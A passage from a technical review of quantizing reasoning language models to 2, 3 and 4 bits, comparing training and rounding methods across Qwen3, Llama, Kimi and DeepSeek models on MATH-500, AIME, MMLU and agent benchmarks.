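| GSM8K | 68.6 | 58.7 | 86 | 87.9 | 84.5 | 96 | 88.2 | 87.3 | 99 |
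| MATH-500 | 91.2 | 73.0 | 80 | 96.9 | 92.2 | 95 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 97 |
| AIME | 41.4 | 12.3 | 30 | 71.2 | 46.9 | 66 | 73.6 | 57.7 | 78 |
| HumanEval | 41.5 | 25.6 | 62 | 63.4 | 47.0 | 74 | 57.3 | 59.8 | 104 |

At 2 bits, the 14B model keeps 78% of its AIME accuracy, about the same share as the 1.7B model keeps on MATH-500 (80%). Reaching a similar share on AIME therefore took more than eight times as many parameters. The 8B model keeps nearly all of its MATH-500 accuracy but loses a third of its AIME accuracy.

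Most of the 2-bit models' improvement on AIME is recovery of accuracy lost to quantization, not the ordinary gain from size. If the 8B model had kept only 30% of its full-precision accuracy, as the 1.7B model did, it would have scored 21% instead of 46.9%. From 8B to 14B, the 2-bit score rose by 10.8 points, while the full-precision score rose by only 2.4.

GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python functions, are less informative here because the models were tested on them without their thinking mode. The 14B model solved only four more HumanEval problems after quantization. Adding the reasoning traces lowered the HumanEval score from 53.0% to 47.0% at 8B and from 65.2% to 59.8% at 14B.

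### Published 2-bit files of the same models

Sukthanker and Cameron ran the same tests on files that other groups had released. Unsloth's files use GGUF, the format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. Of the 2-bit versions, UD-IQ2_XXS is the smallest and Q2_K the largest, and neither was trained after rounding. Bonsai is a family of ternary and 1-bit models from the company PrismML, which hasn't published its training data or method. Sukthanker and Cameron also ran EfficientQAT, an earlier QAT method, on their first text mixture, leaving the head and embeddings at 16 bits. The table gives each file's true bits per parameter and its MATH-500 score in percent.

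| File | 1.7B, bits | 1.7B, score | 8B, bits | 8B, score | 14B, bits | 14B, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkBit | 2.42 | 73.0 | 2.03 | 92.2 | 2.03 | 94.8 |
| UD-IQ2_XXS | 2.82 | 1.0 | 2.54 | 35.2 | 2.42 | 85.2 |
| Q2_K | 3.62 | 41.9 | 3.21 | 91.1 | 3.12 | 95.0 |
| Ternary Bonsai | 2.15 | 46.4 | 2.13 | 83.7 | – | – |
| 1-bit Bonsai | 1.15 | 28.7 | 1.13 | 71.8 | – | – |
| EfficientQAT | 4.65 | 34.2 | 4.25 | 71.9 | 3.60 | 85.4 |

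With UD-IQ2_XXS, reasoning seems to return between 8B and 14B. With Q2_K it seems to return between 1.7B and 8B, and with ThinkBit most of it is already there at 1.7B. All three are "2-bit" versions of the same models, so whether a model recovers its reasoning depends on the quantization method and file size as well as on parameter count.

Q2_K outperforms UD-IQ2_XXS partly because it stores more bits. At 14B, training makes up for about one bit per parameter, since ThinkBit at 2.03 bits matches Q2_K at 3.12, although Q2_K scores higher on AIME (63.0% to 57.7%). At 1.7B, training makes up for more. The untrained file needs between 3.62 and 4.37 bits per parameter to match ThinkBit, because the next size up, a "3-bit" file called Q3_K_M, scores 84.3%.

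Part of ThinkBit's lead over EfficientQAT in the table comes from training on long reasoning traces, which EfficientQAT did not use. Without them, ThinkBit scored 86.6% at 8B, still well ahead of EfficientQAT's 71.9%. Different recipes also restore different abilities. The ternary Bonsai model at 1.7B is far behind ThinkBit on MATH-500 but scores 48.2% on HumanEval, compared with 25.6% for ThinkBit and 41.5% for the full-precision model.

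### Smaller models with more bits

On MATH-500, a model with ordinary quantization does about as well per gigabyte as a 2-bit trained model with about three times as many weights. Qwen3-0.6B scores 76.0% at 8 bits in 0.64 GB and 69.2% at 4 bits in 0.40 GB, while the trained 2-bit 1.7B model scores 73.0% in 0.52 GB. The 1.7B model is ahead on other tests, including GSM8K, where it scores 58.7%, compared with 41.7% for the 8-bit 0.6B model.

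The same thing happens at larger sizes. Qwen3-4B at 4 bits scores 96.3% on MATH-500 and 65.3% on AIME, beating the 2-bit 14B model on both tests. It takes up 2.50 GB, two-thirds of the larger model's memory. Kim and colleagues found that higher precision often beat larger size on AIME, but they tested nothing below 4 bits. Sukthanker and Cameron's results extend that pattern to 2 bits, at least for these sizes.

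The 2-bit files also don't yet save as much memory in use as on disk. The serving software that Sukthanker and Cameron used reads 4 bits for every codeword, so the 14B model took up 9.3 GiB when loaded, compared with 3.74 GB on disk. It generated 150 tokens per second, up from 86 at 16 bits, while the 1.7B model was no faster than at 16 bits.

### Finishing a trace and answering correctly

Because Sukthanker and Cameron count only answers from closed traces, their scores are the product of two rates:

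accuracy = share of traces closed × accuracy on closed traces

| MATH-500 (%) | Traces closed | Accuracy on closed traces | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, 16-bit | 99.2 | 91.9 | 91.2 |
| 1.7B, Q2_K | 56.0 | 74.7 | 41.9 |
| 1.7B, ThinkBit before reasoning traces | 86.0 | 54.2 | 46.7 |
| 1.7B, ThinkBit | 87.1 | 83.8 | 73.0 |
| 8B, UD-IQ2_XXS | 39.6 | 89.0 | 35.2 |
| 8B, ThinkBit | 95.4 | 96.7 | 92.2 |
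| 14B, UD-IQ2_XXS | 94.6 | 90.1 | 85.2 |
| 14B, ThinkBit | 98.3 | 96.5 | 94.8 |

The UD-IQ2_XXS files score 50 points higher at 14B than at 8B, but their accuracy on closed traces hardly changes (89.0% at 8B and 90.1% at 14B). The apparent recovery of reasoning is therefore mostly due to the larger model finishing its traces.

Accuracy on closed traces probably overstates the ability of models that close few of them, since the problems they finish are likely to be the easier ones. To avoid this, Sukthanker and Cameron stopped the 1.7B models after a fixed number of thinking tokens and made them answer. ThinkBit (before training on the reasoning traces) and Q2_K then tied at every limit, scoring 40% to 43%. Q2_K scored 27.8% in this test without the forced answer, so a good part of its loss came from failing to stop thinking.

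Raising the limit from 1,000 to 16,000 thinking tokens substantially improved only the full-precision model, from 74.2% to 90.0%, while ThinkBit went from 40.6% to 41.0%. Alimaskina and colleagues saw a similar result with the 2-bit Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond, where a longer trace added almost no correct answers.

The stages of ThinkBit fix different failures. Adding recalibration before QAT raised the share of closed traces from 57.2% to 69.6%. The codeword search left that share about the same but raised accuracy on closed traces from 51.3% to 61.7%. Training on reasoning traces also mainly improved accuracy (third and fourth rows of the table).

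### Perplexity and multiple-choice averages miss the damage

Sukthanker and Cameron removed stages one at a time from the 1.7B model and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, the average score on seven short tests (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, MMLU, WinoGrande, HellaSwag, PIQA and LAMBADA), and the score on MATH-500. They did this before adding the reasoning traces, so the complete method scores 43.0% here rather than 73.0%.

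| Version of Qwen3-1.7B | Perplexity | Seven-test average (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16.67 | 58.9 | 91.2 |
| ThinkBit, all stages | 16.54 | 54.6 | 43.0 |
| No recalibration | 16.68 | 54.5 | 37.0 |
| No codeword search | 16.53 | 53.7 | 35.0 |
| Neither | 16.53 | 54.8 | 32.1 |
| Every matrix at 2 bits, GPTQ start | 16.74 | 54.4 | 28.4 |

Removing a stage changed the seven-test average by less than a point, within the preset 1.5-point margin, but lowered MATH-500 scores by 6.0 to 14.6 points. Three of the 2-bit models have better perplexity than the full-precision model, partly because the training text included Wikipedia, but all three solve fewer than half as many problems as it does.

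This is probably because these measures supply correct text and check the next word or a short answer, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. Suppose quantization gives a model a 1 in 10,000 chance at each token of falling into a loop it can't leave. The effect on perplexity would be too small to notice, but the model would avoid such loops in only 61% of 5,000-token traces (0.9999^5000).

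Choosing between versions by the usual averages would sometimes select the worse reasoner. On the first training mixture, QAT raised retention on the seven tests from 73% to 84% but lowered the MATH-500 score by 4.5 points. Scaling laws fitted to loss are therefore also of limited use for predicting 2-bit reasoning. Perplexity detects severe damage, such as in the smallest 2-bit LLaMA and Qwen3 models, where it reaches the thousands, but it can't rank models that are all close to the original. HumanEval isn't a reliable substitute, because the version without codeword search scored higher on it than the complete method (24.4% to 17.7%).

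### Other ways to train a 2-bit reasoning model

In *Right On Q*, Zheng and colleagues trained 2-bit Qwen3 models on text that the quantized models had generated. At each step, the quantized model answers prompts, the full-precision model computes its own probabilities for every next token in those answers, and training pulls the quantized model's probabilities towards them. The quantized model therefore practises continuing from its own mistakes, which the retrained 2.79-bit Qwen3-0.6B did not.

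Before this training, the 1.7B model repeated itself more as its answers got longer, with repeated tokens making up 6.7% of the first 4,000 tokens and 21.1% of those after 8,000. After 100 training steps, the share was about 1% throughout. The finished models scored 69.3% on MATH-500 at 1.7B, 87.1% at 4B and 90.6% at 8B, a few points below ThinkBit at the sizes they share. On AIME they scored 10.4%, 34.8% and 44.1%, compared with 41.9%, 70.4% and 71.9% at full precision. The 4B and 8B models are nearly equal at full precision, so most of the nine-point gap between their 2-bit versions comes from the 8B model recovering more of its full-precision accuracy.

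Zheng and colleagues also quantized Qwen3-8B to 2 bits with AutoRound, the method The Kaitchup probably used for its files. The model solved 60.9% of GSM8K and 34.0% of MATH-500, compared with 1.3% and 1.5% when quantized with GPTQ. Alimaskina and colleagues' 8B model scored 52.7% and 17.2%, which is much closer to AutoRound on GSM8K and about midway between the two methods on MATH-500.

Okoshi, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantization-Aware Training for Ultra-Low-Bit Reasoning LLMs*, trained 2-bit models in two stages. They first trained each layer in turn to reproduce its original output, using 80% reasoning text and 20% web text, and then fine-tuned the scales of the whole model on reasoning text. Their 2-bit Qwen3-8B averaged 55.1% over five tests, 50 points above the GPTQ version but 25 below the full-precision model. It kept 86% of full-precision accuracy on MATH-500 but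 only 39% on LiveCodeBench.

The mixture of calibration text affects which abilities the model keeps. After the first stage alone, the 2-bit 8B model solved 5.3% of MATH-500 when Okoshi and colleagues used only web text and 42.3% when they used only reasoning text. Its score on commonsense tests, however, fell from 63.4% with web text to 55.1% with reasoning text.

*What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* describes a recipe that starts from GPTQ, trains the model to match the full-precision probabilities, and finishes with reinforcement learning. The order matters. Reinforcement learning on a 1.5B model rounded to 3 bits raised its average on three mathematics tests only from 10.4% to 10.8%, since the model rarely found the answer and so there was little to reinforce. Training the model to match the full-precision probabilities first brought the average to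 55.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 56.8%.

At 2 bits, the recipe restored a good deal of mathematical ability but no competitive programming. LiveCodeBench scores were zero at 0.6B, 1.5B and 4B, although the 4B model scored 48.4% at full precision. A 4B model can keep this ability at 2 bits, since one scored 46.6% in *Right On Q*. The difference probably comes from the training text, which was mostly mathematics for this recipe but included code in *Right On Q*.

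Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attend to Your Own Thoughts*, made ternary Qwen3 models without QAT, by learning scales and rounding thresholds from 4 million tokens of calibration text. They compared different kinds of calibration text on the 4B model. Its average accuracy over five mathematics and coding tests was close to zero with web text, 17.4% with questions and answers, and 20.1% when the text also contained traces by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It was 45.6% with traces that the 4B model had written at full precision.

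The table collects MATH-500 scores, in percent, for 2-bit models and for Wang and colleagues' ternary ones.

| Method | 0.6B | 1.5B or 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, in *Right On Q* | – | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 | – | – |
| AutoRound, in *Right On Q* | – | 4.8 | 15.4 | 34.0 | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues (ternary) | – | 38.6 | 58.4 | 63.0 | 76.8 | 85.2 |
| *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* | 20.2 | 55.0 | 78.3 | – | – | – |
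| Okoshi and colleagues | – | 48.6 | 77.1 | 80.4 | – | – |
| Zheng and colleagues | – | 69.3 | 87.1 | 90.6 | – | – |
| Sukthanker and Cameron | – | 73.0 | – | 92.2 | 94.8 | – |

Scores rise with size for every method except GPTQ, but they differ more between methods than between neighbouring sizes. A 1.7B model with the best training beats an 8B model with careful calibration alone. Small differences between rows are unreliable, because the same method can give different results when different groups run it. When Zheng and colleagues reran Okoshi and colleagues' method on the 1.7B model, it scored 60.6%, 12 points above the originally reported score.

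The ternary row shows recovery most clearly. The full-precision models all score between 96.8% and 97.2% on MATH-500 from 4B to 32B, so differences between them can't explain the ternary models' rise from 58.4% to 85.2%. Size can also partly replace QAT, since a 32B ternary model without it does about as well as a 2-bit 4B model trained with it. A 30B mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3 kept 79% of its accuracy, the same as the 14B model, which again suggests that total weight count overstates how well mixture-of-experts models tolerate rounding.

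Training behaves differently below 3 bits. *ParetoQ* reports that QAT at 3 or 4 bits moved the weights by 10% to 20% and left the model close to its original state. At 2 bits and below, the weights moved by about 40%, and the paper describes a drastic change in the model's internal representations. Accuracy levelled off after about 10 billion training tokens at 3 or 4 bits and about 30 billion at 2 bits and below, where it still fell short of full precision.

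ThinkBit's hidden states drifted in the same way, although its changes look smaller, with 6.4% of codewords changed by one step. The relative error of the hidden states grew from 0.21 after the codeword search to 0.37 after QAT, even as the model's predictions improved. ThinkBit also used at most 2.1 billion tokens for QAT, far fewer than it took for gains to level off in *ParetoQ*, and in the runs without reasoning traces the loss was still falling when training stopped. *ParetoQ* covers models of at most 3B parameters, so its token counts may not carry over to larger ones. If they do, longer training would recover more reasoning at 2 bits than any of these models have shown, and probably at smaller sizes.

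## Models of 70 billion parameters and more

Most controlled studies of low-bit reasoning stop at 32 billion parameters. Above that size, researchers have mostly used short multiple-choice tests, and many of the figures for the largest models come from the groups that publish the quantized files.

### Llama-3.1 at 8B and 70B

Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues (*GSQ*, 2026) quantized Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B with several methods. Zhou and colleagues cite the study's 3-bit GPTQ results as evidence that model size matters. The table gives average accuracy in percent on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, where guessing would average 35%. GSQ, the study's own method, learns which level each weight should take, as ThinkBit's codeword search does.

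| Method | 8B, 3-bit | 70B, 3-bit | 8B, 2-bit | 70B, 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantized (16-bit) | 73.7 | 79.0 | 73.7 | 79.0 |
| GPTQ | 59.2 | 77.0 | 37.5 | 57.4 |
| QuIP | 71.0 | 77.5 | 39.2 | 61.6 |
| EfficientQAT | 72.0 | 77.4 | 63.8 | 71.4 |
| GSQ | 72.3 | 78.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 |
| PV-Tuning | – | – | 69.8 | 76.3 |
| QTIP | 72.8 | 78.2 | 69.9 | 77.3 |

With GPTQ at 3 bits, the 8B model kept 62% of its above-chance accuracy and the 70B model kept 95%. This gap mostly reflects a failure of GPTQ on the 8B model rather than a general benefit of size, since every other method lost less than three points at 8B and QTIP kept 98% at both sizes. Dadgarnia and colleagues left one matrix in the second layer of the 8B model at full precision because it was unstable under heavy compression. If GPTQ had to round that matrix, this may account for part of the failure.

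At 2 bits, models quantized with GPTQ kept 7% of their accuracy at 8B and 51% at 70B. The 2-bit Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance on most tests, so plain GPTQ models may start to keep a useful share of their accuracy at 70B, although the two model families differ in more than size. With QTIP, the 2-bit models kept 90% at 8B and 96% at 70B, so the larger model's advantage shrank from 44 points to 6 with the better method. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared rounding methods on smaller models.

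### Codebooks

PV-Tuning and QTIP, the two best methods at 2 bits, don't round each weight separately. Ordinary 2-bit rounding gives four neighbouring weights 4⁴ = 256 possible combinations, which form a regular grid, and many of them resemble no real group of weights. A codebook method also spends 8 bits on the four weights, but uses them to look up one of 256 combinations in a list fitted to the model. The list is the codebook. *BARQ* (2026) counts the cost per weight as

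bits = log₂(K) / d + K × d × b / L + 16 / g

where K is the number of entries, d the number of weights each entry covers, b the bits per number in the codebook, L the number of weights that share the codebook, and g the number that share a scale. With 256 entries of four 16-bit numbers, one codebook for 16.8 million weights and groups of 128, the cost is 2 + 0.001 + 0.125 bits.

Larger codebooks fit the weights better but take up more space. *E8-QAT* (2026) compares against the codebook method AQLM, which it sets up with 65,536 entries. At 2 bits per weight, each entry covers eight weights, so a codebook of 16-bit numbers would add half a bit per weight when spread over 16.8 million weights. *E8-QAT* avoids most of this overhead by sharing one codebook among all the feed-forward matrices in a layer. Larger models have larger matrices, so a codebook adds fewer bits per weight. This is probably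 why PV-Tuning, which fine-tunes an AQLM model, took 2.27 bits per weight at 8B and 2.07 at 70B.

QTIP encodes a long sequence of weights as a path, so the values available to each weight depend on the choices made for earlier weights. This gives it the flexibility of a huge codebook without storing one. QuIP, which did badly at 2 bits, rounds weights separately. Its successor QuIP# uses a codebook, but Dadgarnia and colleagues give no score for it.

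The comparison also includes no chain-of-thought test on the two Llamas, so it has no GSM8K score for the codebook methods. That is a serious gap, because 2-bit versions of Qwen3-1.7B with nearly equal averages on short tests differed by up to 15 points on MATH-500. The high 2-bit scores at 70B therefore don't show that such a model could still reason over thousands of tokens.

### Four and eight bits at 70B and 405B

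At 4 bits, accuracy losses are small at every size. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024) compared Llama-3.1 at 8B, 70B and 405B, and found that models with 4-bit weights kept an average of 99.4% of the full-precision score on one group of standard tests. The worst result in that group, on TruthfulQA, was 96.9% of the full-precision score at 8B and about 98.5% at 70B and 405B. In *Is (Selective) Round-To-Nearest Quantization All You Need?* (2025), 4-bit GPTQ lowered the average on six short tests by 1.0 point at 8B and 0.8 at 70B. But perplexity rose by 5% at 8B and 17% at 70B, so by that measure the larger model changed more.

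Size also doesn't protect a model from an unsuitable rounding scheme:

- On tasks with long inputs, *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) reports an average loss of 10% for Llama-3.1-8B and 4.5% for the 70B model. But with one 4-bit method, BNB-nf4, the 8B model gained 0.6% and the 70B model lost 32%.
- In a test of retrieving facts from Finnish patient records, *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B scored 95.3% at 16 bits, 92.1% at 4 bits and 65.1% at 8 bits. The 8-bit version of DeepSeek's distilled 70B model scored 11.2%, down from 94.8%.

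It is surprising that the Finnish models did worse at 8 bits than at 4, but there is a precedent. *The Uniqueness of LLaMA3-70B Series with Per-Channel Quantization* (2024) found large losses in LLaMA3-70B with 8-bit weights, even with activations at 16 bits. The 8-bit scheme it tested used one scale per channel, so a single outlier could affect thousands of weights. The Finnish models may have failed for the same reason.

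### Total and active parameters

Nearly all models above a few hundred billion parameters are mixture-of-experts models. In each layer, a small network called the router picks the few experts, or feed-forward blocks, that process each token. The size of such a model can therefore be measured by its total parameters or by the parameters it uses per token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion per token, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has a trillion and uses about 32 billion, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (2026).

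Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, and active parameters largely determine how fast it runs. It is less clear which count determines how much rounding harms the model. Each token is affected only by errors in the weights it uses. This suggests that a model with 3 billion active parameters should be about as fragile as a small dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. But the full set of experts may store knowledge more redundantly than a small model can.

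Results for two older models fit either account. In *GEMQ* (2026), DeepSeek-V2-Lite (15.7B total, 2.4B active) scored 27.3% on MMLU with all its experts at 2 bits, down from 54.9%, a retention of 8%. Mixtral-8x7B, which has about three times as many weights in total and five times as many active ones, fell from 67.9% to 42.8% in *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), a retention of 42%. Giving more bits to the more important experts, at the same average of 2 bits, raised that to 59%. These tests didn't use a chain of thought.

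In *RTAQ*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating active from total parameter count. They use long reasoning tests and 16-bit baselines on three models, which each have about 3 billion active parameters but 30, 35 and 80 billion in total. The table gives average accuracy in percent on GSM8K, AIME 2025, AIME 2026, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench. MC-MoE and TileQ are methods designed for mixture-of-experts models, and RTAQ is the study's own method.

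| Method | Bits per expert weight | Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantized | 16 | 82.6 | 87.9 | 83.0 |
| GPTQ | 2.25 | 74.3 | 75.8 | 77.1 |
| TileQ | 2.30–2.32 | 72.4 | 77.2 | 78.8 |
| GSQ | 2.13 | 71.2 | 82.7 | 76.1 |
| MC-MoE | 2.36 | 76.3 | 83.1 | 77.7 |
| RTAQ | 2.02–2.03 | 77.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

The 80B Qwen lost less than half as much as the 35B one with GPTQ and TileQ, slightly more with GSQ and MC-MoE, and about the same with RTAQ. The models also come from different generations, so the table doesn't show whether a larger total size protects a model.

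Quantization harms all three models much less than it harms dense models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. GPTQ reduced the dense Qwen3-4B to 2.1% on MATH-500 at 2 bits, yet the 35B mixture-of-experts model still solved 80% of AIME 2025. This is partly because Choi and colleagues rounded only the experts. The experts hold more than 97% of the weights, but the rest, up to a billion in the 35B model, stay at 16 bits and are used for nearly every token. Up to a third of the weights used for a token may therefore be at full precision, which makes "2-bit" quantization milder for these models than for dense ones.

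The remaining errors resemble those of the dense 2-bit models. When a trace closed, the answer was usually about as reliable as at full precision, but up to 47% of GPTQ's remaining errors came from traces that never closed. Choi and colleagues found that about 2% of the experts are active mainly when the model ends its reasoning. In the 35B model, the router chose 83% of this group at the closing point and only 5–7% during ordinary reasoning. The usual sensitivity measures average over all tokens, so they rank many of these experts as unimportant. RTAQ keeps them at 3 bits. Without that protection, at the same bit budget, the average LiveCodeBench trace grew from 37,500 to 43,100 tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, where about 95% of responses already finished, the protection made traces slightly longer.

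### Models that ship in 4 bits

Some developers now release their largest models with 4-bit expert weights and no 16-bit version, as Moonshot AI did in 2025 with K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of Kimi K2. According to Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, the company used quantization-aware training in the last phase of training, which roughly doubled generation speed, and measured all its benchmark results at 4 bits. The model takes up about 594 GB, compared with just over 1 TB for the earlier 8-bit Kimi K2 (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

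K2 Thinking scored 99.1% on AIME 2025 with a Python tool, so 4-bit weights don't prevent a trillion-parameter model from solving hard problems. But the score is the developer's own, and there is no 16-bit score to compare it with, so the loss from quantization is unknown. The result also doesn't show that size alone makes 4 bits safe, because Moonshot trained the model for 4-bit weights, evidently doubting that size would be enough. In its model card, reproduced in DeepInfra's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, the company warns that quantization often causes substantial losses in thinking models because their outputs are so long.

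The 2026 successor, Kimi K3, also has 4-bit weights from quantization-aware training, and adds 8-bit activations. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active), also ships with 4-bit experts. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 GGUF* points out that converting the model to an 8-bit format would nearly double the file, from 813 to 1,557 GiB, and recover nothing.

OpenAI also released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b with 4-bit experts and no 16-bit version. The one independent result here is for an 8-bit conversion of the smaller model, not its native format. *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this conversion lost up to 57.4% on Bangla tests, while 8-bit versions of two 7B and 8B models kept nearly all of their accuracy. The cause could be the conversion or its calibration text, which may have been only in English, so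 the result is weak evidence about the effects of either 4-bit precision or model size.

Fernanda24, a Hugging Face user, tested a 4-bit version of Qwen3-Coder-480B, which has 35 billion active parameters, on the 225 programming exercises of Aider Polyglot. The 4-bit model solved 137, and the 16-bit model's score corresponds to 139. This suggests that rounding to 4 bits after training does little harm at this size, though the test didn't measure long reasoning.

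### A trillion parameters at 2 bits

Dadgarnia and colleagues also applied GSQ to Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, which are natively 4-bit trillion-parameter models. They reduced all but the shared experts to 2.13 bits. Codebook methods are hard to apply at this scale because fitting the codebooks takes a lot of computation. The baseline is the developer's 4-bit model, so the results show only the loss from 4 bits to about 2.

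K2.5 fell from 89.3% to 76.6% on GPQA-Diamond but rose from 61.4% to 69.4% on LiveCodeBench. Removing half the bits is unlikely to improve a model's programming by eight points, so at least one of the LiveCodeBench scores is probably unreliable. Dadgarnia and colleagues suspected that the GPQA loss came from calibrating only on mathematics and code, so they added scientific and general text for K2.6. The table compares K2.6 with a much smaller model that they quantized using the same kind of mixture.

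| Test (accuracy in %) | Qwen3.6-35B, 16-bit | Qwen3.6-35B, 2-bit | Kimi K2.6, 4-bit | Kimi K2.6, 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.3 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 83.8 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 83.2 |

The smaller model kept 93% of its AIME accuracy and 88% of its above-chance GPQA accuracy, while the larger K2.6 kept 98% and 93%. K2.6's baseline was already rounded to 4 bits, however, so its percentages don't include any accuracy lost in that rounding. K2.6 also scored 93.7% on MATH-500, one point above its baseline. Dadgarnia and colleagues left out other tests on which their evaluation was unstable.

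The effect of calibration text is easier to isolate in the 35B model. When calibrated on only mathematics and code, it scored 70.7% on GPQA-Diamond, six points lower than with the mixture, but its AIME score was the same.

### One- to three-bit files of DeepSeek models

The smallest files of the largest models come from publishers such as Unsloth, which also supply most of the scores. An early example is a 131 GB version of DeepSeek-R1, which stores the model's 671 billion parameters at about 1.6 bits each. In *DeepSeek-R1 Dynamic 1.58-bit*, Unsloth judged this version by the programs it wrote in response to a single prompt for a small game. The model could still write recognisable code, but the test did not measure how much reasoning it had lost.

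Unsloth later reported that a 3-bit DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 75.6% on Aider Polyglot, the test Fernanda24 used. Unsloth pointed out that this beat many full-precision models from other developers, but that comparison doesn't measure how much V3.1 lost through quantization. *DeepSeek V3 0324 Moxin GGUF*, from moxin-org, offers files of 1.76 to 2.70 bits per weight and compares them only with other low-bit files, not with the full-precision model.

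AtomicChat's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 GGUF* evaluates the model more systematically, measuring perplexity on Wikipedia text and how often each file's most likely next token matches the original model's. The original model has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and its experts already take 4.25 bits per weight.

| Bits per expert weight | File size (GB) | Perplexity | Same top token (%) |
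|---|---|---|---|
| 4.25 (original) | 162.1 | 4.53 | 100.0 |
| 4.25 (other weights converted) | 154.5 | 4.54 | 87.4 |
| 3.20 | 118.2 | 4.67 | 85.4 |
| 2.58 | 96.8 | 5.14 | 81.5 |
| 2.06 | 78.5 | 5.79 | 77.5 |
| 1.81 | 70.2 | 6.38 | 74.5 |

In the second row, the publisher kept the same experts as in the first and changed only the storage format of the remaining 4% of weights. Even so, the top token differed at about one position in eight, which is as much disagreement as all the later cuts to the experts added. The graphics card also affects the results, since the original file had a perplexity of 4.54 on one card and 4.34 on another. AtomicChat says that errors below 3 bits grow faster in this model than in one trained at 16 bits, because this model has no spare precision, but it did not test a 16-bit model for comparison. It also ran no chain-of-thought test.

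In November 2026, Unsloth reported agent scores for a "1-bit" file of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: 65.8% on DeepSWE, which tests software engineering, and 69.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a command line. Unsloth lists 54.4% and 82.7% for the older V4-Flash-0731 as DeepSeek released it. Because these are different versions of the model, comparing their scores does not show how much performance V4.1-Flash keeps after quantization.

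When Unsloth released the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, it advised against using 1-bit files for agent work. That model's 1-bit files loop, return empty answers and fail to call tools. Files that chose the same next token as the original model about 77% of the time reproduced the first 32 tokens of its output on fewer than one prompt in ten. The V4.1-Flash results suggest that larger models may stay usable at bit widths where a 27B model fails, though Unsloth had also changed its method between the two releases.

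Dadgarnia and colleagues independently tested one of Unsloth's files, a "1-bit" Kimi K2.5 that averages 2.4 bits, on five kinds of agent task, including database queries and online shopping. Its average score was 45.6, compared with 56.2 for the original 4-bit model and 48.4 for a GSQ version of about the same size. The largest loss was on tasks that use a knowledge graph, where the score fell from 57 to 39.

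## Knowledge tests compared with reasoning tests

The 2023 LLaMA study concluded that added size helps reasoning more than it helps MMLU scores. The 2-bit models that Sukthanker and Cameron trained allow a better check, because the same three models were tested on MMLU, MATH-500 and AIME, and each has a full-precision score. The table compares their losses relative to full precision by three measures.

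| Measure | Test | 1.7B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | MMLU | 8.5 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Points lost | MATH-500 | 18.2 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Points lost | AIME | 29.1 | 24.3 | 15.9 |
| Retention (%) | MMLU | 72 | 83 | 87 |
| Retention (%) | MATH-500 | 80 | 95 | 97 |
| Retention (%) | AIME | 30 | 66 | 78 |
| Rise in wrong answers (%) | MMLU | 19 | 30 | 29 |
| Rise in wrong answers (%) | MATH-500 | 207 | 152 | 108 |
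| Rise in wrong answers (%) | AIME | 50 | 84 | 60 |

The 2023 claim looks right when losses are counted in points. Between 1.7B and 14B, the loss shrinks by 85% on MATH-500 but by only 22% on MMLU. The gap is much smaller in retention, which rises by 17 points on MATH-500 and 15 on MMLU. The full-precision MMLU score climbs from 55.5% to 77.1%, so a similar number of lost points is a smaller share of the score. By the third measure, the percentage increase in wrong answers, size doesn't protect knowledge at all, since the increase on MMLU is larger at 14B than at 1.7B.

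MATH-500 can also understate how much ability large models lose, because full-precision Qwen3-14B solves 97.5% of it and could get somewhat worse without failing many problems. AIME is a fairer comparison with MMLU because the full-precision models score similarly on the two tests. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for a perfect score, they reach 41, 64 and 69 on MMLU and 41, 71 and 74 on AIME. At 1.7B, where the full-precision scores are equal, the 2-bit model keeps 72% of its MMLU accuracy and 30% of its AIME accuracy. The AIME figure rises much faster with size, but at 14B it is only slightly above the 72% that MMLU had at 1.7B. In these tests, increasing size therefore restores more reasoning than knowledge, but it takes a larger model to keep a similar share of reasoning accuracy.

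In Zhou and colleagues' comparison of Qwen3 sizes, reasoning and knowledge recovered similarly at 3 bits. That study used mostly short reasoning tests and a method without retraining, and either could explain why its result differs. Results for Unsloth's 2-bit files, also made without retraining, show that how reasoning recovery compares with knowledge recovery can depend on the model sizes chosen. The table gives retention in percent, calculated from Sukthanker and Cameron's scores.

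| File and test | 1.7B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| UD-IQ2_XXS, MMLU | 3 | 71 | 77 |
| UD-IQ2_XXS, MATH-500 | 1 | 36 | 87 |
| UD-IQ2_XXS, AIME | 0 | 1 | 36 |
| Q2_K, MMLU | 49 | 88 | 94 |
| Q2_K, MATH-500 | 46 | 94 | 97 |
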